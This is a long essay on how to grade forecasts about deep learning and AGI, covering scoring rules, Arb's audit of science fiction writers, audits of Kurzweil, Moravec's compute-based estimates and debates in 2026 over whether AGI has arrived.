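# Who forecast deep learning and AGI best, and how to judge a forecaster's record

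## Background: the kinds of forecast, the scoring rules and the outcome so far

In 2023 the writer Gwern Branwen claimed in an online discussion that "everyone except Shane Legg was wrong" about the prospects and timing of deep learning. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program built from simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the program's outputs. Today's chatbots and image generators are all built this way. Some people think deep learning has already produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Very few people in 2008 expected any of this.

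Legg co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, and is its chief AGI scientist. Branwen, who usually signs himself Gwern, is an independent essayist, best known in AI for arguing in 2020 that larger networks would keep acquiring new abilities. His 2023 remark answered a question about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who in 2008 had mocked neural networks for still being promoted as revolutionary after thirty years. Gwern replied that Yudkowsky's main objection had concerned safety, since nobody could see how a network reached its answers, and that this objection still stood. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern himself and nearly everyone in their circle.

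He then assessed other forecasters. Legg had expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s, half because computers were getting faster and half because of exciting discoveries in neuroscience, most of which later proved irrelevant to the systems that worked. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had extrapolated computer power since the 1980s, was "pretty good" but gave too little weight to training and too much to robots, and tended to predict dates that were too early. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, came late and published little. His belief in a "big blob of compute" has held up, though some of his other views have not. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the loudest promoters of neural networks, had little to show in 2008 beyond winning a handwritten-digit contest. He described Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as denying that language models could act as agents at all.

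Gwern took part himself and gave this verdict from memory. He attached no probabilities to anyone's views and set no rule for what counted as wrong. Elsewhere he wrote that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted the theory held by Schmidhuber, Moravec, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and a few others, and that even their dates were more or less correct. That is consistent with his list of one only if "right" means something different in each statement.

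### Mechanism, date and consequences

A mechanism forecast is a prediction about which method will work. Gwern made one in *The Scaling Hypothesis* when he argued that simple networks would grow steadily more intelligent as builders added computing power and data. A date forecast is a prediction about when a stated ability or event will arrive, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A consequence forecast is a prediction about what the technology will be like once it exists and how it will affect people. According to Gwern, Amodei made one in 2013, when he seemed to expect that neural networks would have no particular goals, or would be easy to confine to looking up facts and answering questions.

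People often succeed at one kind of forecast and fail at another. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky was right that networks would be opaque but wrong about how soon they would matter, while Legg got the method and the decade right for reasons that were only half good. The kinds of forecast also differ in practical value. A student who backed neural networks in 2008 would have chosen the right field even with no date in mind, but one who predicted the date perfectly and backed the wrong method could have wasted a career.

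Forecasts about consequences are the hardest to grade. Gwern counted Amodei's 2013 view as a failure because language models had turned out so human-like. Another participant in the same discussion thought they had turned out more like an oracle, an AI that answers questions and takes no action, than people had expected. Both were judging the same systems in the same year, and neither had a rule from 2013 for grading the forecast.

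### Resolution, calibration and two scores

Resolution is the decision, by stated rules, whether a predicted event happened. Some forecasts are easy to resolve. The International Mathematical Olympiad publishes its marks and its threshold for a gold medal, so forecasts that an AI would win gold by 2025 came true when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 that year, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is harder to resolve, because it didn't specify how many agents, what work they would do, or who would employ them.

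AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard that covers both predictions. By early September 2026, the site had settled five of its eleven forecasts, and only the Olympiad medal was a hit. The four misses were Altman's forecast about agents, Musk's 2025 date, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. This low hit rate doesn't represent forecasters in general, because the site collects "the loudest public predictions" rather than a fair sample.

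The scoring rule also affects how good a forecaster's record looks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. Most other groups had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd measured how far off the forecasts were, whereas a hit-or-miss rule treats an event that comes six months late the same as one that never comes. Executives who did rather well by Todd's measure can therefore look reckless under a hit-or-miss rule.

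Hit-or-miss grading also ignores how sure the forecaster was. When forecasters state probabilities, a grader can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a calibration record on it. Calibration is also not enough by itself. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which days are more likely to be wet.

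The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 as a way to grade individual forecasts. In its simple yes-or-no form, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not.

- If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
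- If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who gives everything a 50% chance scores 0.25 every time. One whose 70% forecasts come true seven times in ten averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on them, which is only slightly better. A single score of 0.49 is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement, because three in ten 70% forecasts should fail.

Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what she announces, and it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so exaggerating or hedging makes her expected score worse.

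The log score has the same property. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is 0 and worse forecasts have more negative scores. With natural logarithms, the 70% forecast scores ln 0.7, about −0.36, if the event happens, and ln 0.3, about −1.20, if it does not. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a log score of −4.6. One who says 100% and is wrong, or gives 0% to something that then happens, gets a Brier score of 1 but a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

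A date forecast can be scored with the same arithmetic if it is restated as a yes-or-no question with a deadline and a probability, such as a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Most of the early writing about deep learning contains no such probability, so graders have to rely on judgement and rating scales.

### From handwritten digits to reasoning models

Around 2008 neural networks had a poor reputation, even among people who wanted them to succeed. They had performed well on a few tasks, most of them small. In a 2007 lecture Hinton described a network whose layers narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened again. He trained it on unlabelled images of handwriting to reproduce its input, then added a small labelled step to convert the compressed version into characters. It worked, and it shared several features with later systems, notably the use of large amounts of unlabelled data,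 though most observers at the time saw it as a good way to read digits.

In 2012 AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet photo-recognition contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. Deep learning then spread from field to field. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern recalls being "perturbed" as he watched, because the method was strongest in the areas that had always been hardest for AI and kept improving as the networks grew.

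In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Many specialists had thought such a win was a decade away.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, and although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of internet text, it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern admits that this surprised him, because he had thought the gains from size were starting to flatten and that by 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the gains had not flattened. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in November 2022. Reasoning models came next, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Developers train these models through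 trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering, which brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Claude, the company's model, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check each logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof as correct a day later. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the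 subject. No human yet fully understands the result, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize.

Results elsewhere are less even. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects its scores. Astra reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it works through a command line. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves. Changing the software made a large difference, which is a reason for caution about any single score. These scores are also going out of date quickly, since OpenAI had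 released Astra 6.2 by late November.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on longer jobs. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that has no public instructions and wrote six games for it. When asked for original research, it found a question, data and a clever design, and estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model cut nothing, and it did not register its plan in advance, although Mollick had told it to. It also did not notice that the course website it built, though accurate, was joyless. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*, also still finds AI systems "remarkably bad" at prose.

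AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the benchmark index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Humans remain in charge of the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI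 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests of public models that measurement itself is becoming a problem.

### Has AGI arrived?

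Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, greeted Astra's launch with "Welcome to the AGI era" and later said he personally thinks "we're there". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI made no official declaration; his own verdict is "proto-AGI". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. Both men sell the technology, and AGI Society observes that neither offered a definition or a test. After the Riemann proof, Musk went further and announced superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Several Australian specialists rejected OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

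Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came with the first large language models, because users could then ask for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed the term before companies took it up, wants a system that learns far better than a human from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another of those researchers, uses Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set, of which a machine should complete at least eight. Mollick asks only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says that AI is "almost" there. In *Quickly, There’s No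 Time*, thezvi complains that even people who forecast AI for a living mean different events by their "timelines". Some mean the full automation of AI research, while others mean a system that can do every digital task.

There is therefore no agreed way to resolve a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Someone who in 2010 gave a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 has a Brier score of 0.09 by Agüera y Arcas's standard, under which AGI has already arrived. By Bach's standard it has not, and the same forecast will score 0.49 if that is still true at the deadline. It is probably fairest to judge each forecaster by the definition they gave, if they gave one. By Legg's definition, for instance, AGI has presumably not arrived, since he has just raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

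Mechanism forecasts are easier to grade. Neural networks did work at scale, and a grader can credit the people who expected this without settling what AGI is. The stronger claim, that scale is *enough* for AGI, can't be graded until AGI is defined.

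## How old qualitative predictions are graded

Someone grading how well a writer in 1964 or 1999 foresaw the present usually has only prose to work with. The grader has to decide which sentences are predictions, what they meant, when they were due, whether they came true and how surprising they were.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he wanted people who had thought seriously about technology but whose fame did not depend on having been right. Arb therefore ignored their fiction and graded predictions from their essays, books and interviews.

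### From prose to a score

Arb's researchers first collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Jonny Spicer says in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the whole project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent on collection. The choice of texts affects the score, because a grader who started from magazine lists of predictions that came true would find a much better record than one who read everything.

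Next, Arb extracted the predictions, partly with pattern-matching software and partly by hand, and dropped any that had no bearing on technology. It isn't always clear where one prediction ends and the next begins. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer who later graded him marked the first half false and the second half true. That is one hit in two if the halves count as separate predictions, but a miss with some partial credit if they count as one. Splitting can also multiply failures. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, one grader will count four misses and another will count one.

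The grader then needs a date. Most of the predictions had none, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This keeps them in the sample, but whether they are overdue then depends on that assumption. Dates that are stated can also be misread. Arb at first took a 1990 book by Asimov to predict permanent cities in space within ten years, because most of the book's predictions were about the year 2000. After a reader asked about the context, Arb's data collector found that the section gave no date more precise than the year 3000 and removed the prediction from the graded set.

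It is harder to settle what a prediction meant. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked this wrong. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a reader objected that Heinlein wrote this eight years before the first satellite and had been proved right. The data collector replied that Heinlein had meant mass travel, because in the lead-up to the claim a husband tells his wife that she will retire to the Moon when she is old and frail. The reader then checked the book and conceded that the context considerably favoured Arb's reading.

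Only now can the grader judge whether the prediction came true. Arb's correctness scale has three values:

- 2: unambiguously right
- 1: ambiguous, or a near miss
- 0: unambiguously wrong

Arb also gave each prediction a difficulty score, a rating of how surprising it was when the author made it:

- 1: already generally known
- 2: expert consensus
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
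- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

To rate a prediction's difficulty, a grader has to reconstruct what informed people expected decades ago while already knowing what happened. Arb and Karnofsky disagreed about Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would one day be able to contact a friend anywhere on Earth without knowing where the friend was. Arb first rated its difficulty higher, then lowered it to 3. Karnofsky thinks it is more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions that kept a 4.

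One of Asimov's predictions shows how the two scales work together. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people could use a telephone's screen to see whoever they were calling, study documents and photographs, and read passages from books. The date is explicit, and he predicted only what the screen *can* be used for, so the grader has to show that phones could do these things, not how many people read books on them. Smartphones could do all of them by 2014, so the prediction earns a 2 for correctness. Its difficulty depends on how the grader divides the sentence. The Bell telephone company was exhibiting a video telephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, so video calls alone look like a 3. Reading books and documents on the same screen is an odd enough detail to deserve a 4. Karnofsky lists the whole sentence among the predictions that met his strictest criteria, which required a difficulty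 of at least 4, and says it would have impressed him even in 2004.

### What Arb found

Karnofsky counted only predictions for at least 30 years ahead. He calculated the hit rate by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out ambiguous cases.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / ambiguous | 23 / 29 / 14 | 129 / 148 / 48 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
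| Hit rate, all predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate, technology only | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Hit rate, difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
| Hit rate, technology, difficulty 4 or 5, stated date | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Karnofsky rates Asimov highest because his predictions were detailed and not obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov said that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but people would be planning a manned expedition. Clarke has a similar hit rate, but many of his hits amount to saying that progress would be unexciting, and many of his predictions concern details of rocketry that are hard to score. Heinlein looks bad, partly because several of his hits were safe, such as that nobody would travel in time. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure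 for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it, so he was bound to get one right.

Heinlein's difficult predictions failed more often than his easier ones, as you would expect, but Asimov's and Clarke's did not. Asimov was right on 48% of his difficult predictions and 42% of the rest, and Clarke was right on 58% of his difficult predictions and 45% of the rest. The samples are small, so this could be chance. Hindsight could also explain it, since an odd detail looks prescient rather than silly once it has come true.

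Arb offered five dollars for every cell of its spreadsheet that a critic persuaded it to change. It had marked Heinlein right for predicting that a continent-wide radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. After a reader complained, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader wanted it marked as a miss. They never agreed about another of his lines from 1949, that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. Arb thought he meant cheap tickets for ordinary customers, while the reader thought he meant that the technology would be ready as soon as somebody paid for it.

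The science fiction writer John C. Wright graded Heinlein more kindly. In *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions*, he judged a list of twenty "on the whole, both bold and accurate". His scale ran from A for a bull's-eye to D for a clear miss, and he gave a B to accurate predictions whose opposite would have seemed absurd. Considering the opposite is a quick check on whether a prediction was too easy, and it doesn't require knowing what experts thought at the time.

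### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's 7%

Karnofsky was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked sceptically how good past thinkers were at predicting the future if one didn't select those famous for being right. Karnofsky thinks AI could make this the most important century in history, and many people dismiss any such claim because they think nobody can see that far ahead. He concluded that the three writers had done about as well as a thoughtful person might do at any unfamiliar task. He argued that their hit rate of around 50% on hard questions was enough to make long-range forecasts worth taking seriously.

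He found a similar rate in an older study. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a work of professional futurism, and in 2002 the researcher Albright assessed 100 of its forecasts. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident, because he took them to be 90–95% sure of what they wrote. If they meant 90%, their average Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but maintains that they were able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.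 A 45% hit rate is compatible with both claims.

A few months after Karnofsky's post, the programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, the highest score on the list. The predictions of several others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague to score. For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as good predictors, which he admitted could bias the comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that correctly predicted the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system.

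He thought that depth of knowledge made the difference. The futurists applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to subjects they understood at a "cocktail party" level, and they rarely reviewed their mistakes. Dixon, for instance, correctly predicted that people would back up their data online, but he reasoned that a home backup would take thousands of floppy disks, even though larger disks and tape were already on sale.

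Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Luu counts near misses as misses, while Karnofsky leaves them out. Counting every ambiguous case in Arb's data as a miss lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. All three still score far above Kurzweil and Kaku, even though this rule is harsher than Luu's, which drops truly ambiguous cases.

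The rest must come from which predictions were in the sample. Luu refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome can prove them wrong, and he found such statements among Arb's hits. Arb also marked as right a passage by Asimov that consisted only of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Other hits were only predictions that an existing trend, such as worry about pollution, would grow. Removing these hits would lower the rates further, but nobody can know by how much without regrading the whole set. The predictions also differ in boldness. Most of Luu's futurists foresaw many revolutionary changes, while many of Clarke's hits were predictions that progress would be unexciting.

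Karnofsky's sample has its own problems. One commenter suspected that science fiction writers are counted among the Big Three partly because their visions of the future age well, which would mean Karnofsky had selected for accuracy after all. Another pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist in his day and was often invited to discuss the future on television.

The two also disagree about what the old record implies for AI forecasts. Karnofsky thinks current AI forecasts deserve more trust than the Big Three's, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, weighed counterarguments and trained themselves in calibration. Luu replies that stating a probability doesn't help if the number going into the model is a guess, and he accuses Karnofsky of rounding the evidence up at every stage. John Wentworth, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, expected the modern reports to do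 somewhat worse than the Big Three, because the people writing them partly aim to look respectable. Arb's data collector answered that the Big Three were also strongly biased, towards being entertaining.

Luu's strictness has also drawn objections. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one critic made a common complaint about grading forecasts only as right or wrong. Under such a rule, a forecast made fifty years ahead that is off by one year gets the same zero as one that never comes true. Another reader was annoyed that Luu criticized futurists for sounding too certain but refused to grade their hedged predictions. On reflection, the reader decided that saying only that something "may" happen is worse than either predicting it outright or giving a probability.

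### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is the only person whom both Luu and other graders have scored. He is best known for predicting human-level AI by 2029, but his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also describes life in 2009 and 2019 in great detail. He has claimed that 127 of 147 predictions came true, the source of the often repeated figure of 86%. Twelve of the 127 were only "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Without them the figure is 78%. He has also claimed 102 out of 108, or 94%.

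Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers graded as many as they liked as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website called Youtopia, graded the same predictions, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The two groups' success rates for Kurzweil differ by 12 points, but both are less than half the rate he claimed for himself.

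The data behind this are limited. Luu counted 506 grades in the first group, about three for each prediction, and only two people graded more than half of the list.

Armstrong found many more graders for the 2019 predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) reports 3,078 grades from 34 people on 105 predictions. Kurzweil did much worse over twenty years than over ten. Of the grades, 52% were an outright "false" and 12% an outright "true", and the two false categories together outnumbered the two true ones by almost three to one. Armstrong still thanked Kurzweil for having "the guts and the courtesy" to write down dated predictions, and suspected that most people's predictions would have been a lot worse.

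Karnofsky reported the 52% as a share of predictions, but it is a share of grades. If half the graders call every prediction true and the other half call every one false, 50% of the grades are "true" even though the two halves disagree on every prediction. Luu objected that the pooled figure was meaningless, especially as graders could skip questions. Skipping probably did little harm, because the list was in random order and a grader who stopped early had still graded a nearly random sample. Armstrong also reports that removing the four people who left gaps did not change the results to two significant figures. But Luu is still right on the main point that finding what fraction of predictions came true requires combining the grades on each one.

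The answer depends on how. Luu averaged the grades, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and found that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average below 1.5. The LessWrong critic removed nine people with many missing answers and tried several rules on the remaining data:

| Rule for calling a prediction "true" | Predictions that pass, of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median grade is "true" | 6 |
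| Average grade below 2 | 8 |
| Most common grade is "true" | 14 |

Kurzweil's success rate therefore ranges from 3% to 13% on a single set of votes. The strictest rule gives dissenters a lot of influence. If one grader in eight says "false" and the rest say "true", that is enough to raise the average to 1.5. An equally strict rule for false predictions, an average of at least 4.5, still counts 32 as false. So Kurzweil's success rate is uncertain, but he has more misses than hits under a rule that treats both alike.

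Some of the disagreement came from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used. The most common grade was "true", but many people marked it false or weakly false, and the average was about 2.5. They may have differed over what "widely" meant, or not looked up the numbers. People also disagreed about ordinary facts. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 short-range wireless would connect five kinds of computer equipment. One reader objected to a grade of "partially true" because the claim seemed right for microphones, wrong for displays and mostly wrong for the other three. Someone else replied that most desktop microphones still had wires.

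Raw agreement between graders can also be misleading, because some of it happens by chance. If two people each mark three-quarters of the predictions false and choose which ones at random, they will still agree on an average of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders each marked three-quarters of the predictions false and agreed on 80% of them, their kappa would be only (0.8 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or about 0.47.

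These grades don't show how well someone else would have done. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far above chance, but several readers asked what the chance rate was, and he acknowledged that predictions so varied have no obvious base rate. A forecaster can also raise the figure by adding safe predictions, or by making many that will all be right or wrong together, such as a dozen about the speed of computers. Luu found that Kurzweil's hits tended to be dull ones, such as the prediction of no great economic collapse. A commenter on the 2009 audit found less obvious hits among the predictions for 2019. He thought Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology, but that speech transcription and everyday translation apps had arrived in the last few years before the deadline, and that few people in 1999 would have predicted them from the methods of the time.

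### Grading with language models

Grading by hand is slow, which is why so few people's records have been graded this way. Spicer, who works at Sage, tested whether language models could extract and score predictions from texts that people had collected. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star* and compared the results with Arb's. He had first tried Asimov's article in the *New York Times*, but the model's content filter often blocked it.

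GPT-4o was too inconsistent to use. It found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with its settings fixed to reduce randomness. The reasoning model o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, it listed 15 predictions, which covered 10 of the 14 in Arb's data. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because he had asked only for predictions about technology. It also missed predictions of a space station and a return to the Moon, which it had probably merged with others about space.

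Of the ten that matched, Spicer's model gave seven the same correctness score as Arb. With so few, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Because the model tended to be harsher than Arb, Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the scores closer, so this wasn't an independent check on either grader. He thought that more examples would raise the agreement to about 90%. He did not try to have the model rate difficulty, which he expected to be harder. Arb's correctness and difficulty scales have since been used to grade a scenario about AI that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

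If grading were easier, many more people could be examined, and somebody would have to choose them. Spicer (2025) asked readers whom to evaluate in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, and the suggestions included Napoleon, Henry Kissinger, John von Neumann and Yudkowsky. One reader wanted him to choose at random among people who had made predictions about AI without becoming famous for them. The reader warned that a comparison of people already famous for their views on scaling, such as Gwern and Marcus, would be cherry-picked and not something to cite to a policymaker.

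## Dates from comparing computers with brains: Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, isn't due yet, so the volunteers who graded his other predictions couldn't grade it. Readers can still check his reasoning, which compared computers with the human brain. Moravec had made such comparisons since the 1970s, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy redid the comparison for deep learning.

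The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does and how fast computing is getting cheaper, then calculates the year in which that much computing will be affordable. This gives a date for the hardware, so to forecast AGI the forecaster must also assume when the software will exist.

If computers are too weak to match the brain by a factor of G, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every T years, the wait is T × log₂ G years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec estimated that a personal computer in 1999 was about a million times too weak to do the work of a human brain, a gap of about 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the 1990s, the gap closes in 2019. At the 1980s pace of one every 18 months it closes in 2029, and at the older pace of one every two years it closes in 2039. A hundredfold error about the brain adds or removes fewer than seven doublings,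 which moves the hardware date by roughly seven to thirteen years. An error of six months in the doubling time moves it by about ten years.

### Moravec's three attempts

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was trying to make a vehicle steer itself by television camera, and his program needed several minutes for each image. He decided that the computers were far too slow.

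In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a million-point image. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to do one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. His separate estimate of the gap, from the number of neurons, was also about a million. He expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would then buy enough computing power to match a brain. If software "keeps pace", he wrote, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear around 1988.

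AI laboratories didn't even get the hardware. Their computers became much cheaper but stayed at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) until 1990. In 1974 Moravec had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, but by the end of the decade he could see that nobody would pay for it.

For his next attempt, Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, started from the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation:

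- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
- Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions a second, which is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS.

In 1988 he scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so his estimate rose to 100 trillion operations a second, or 100 million MIPS.

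Moravec thought chess supported the new figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that share, so the comparison is weak evidence. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

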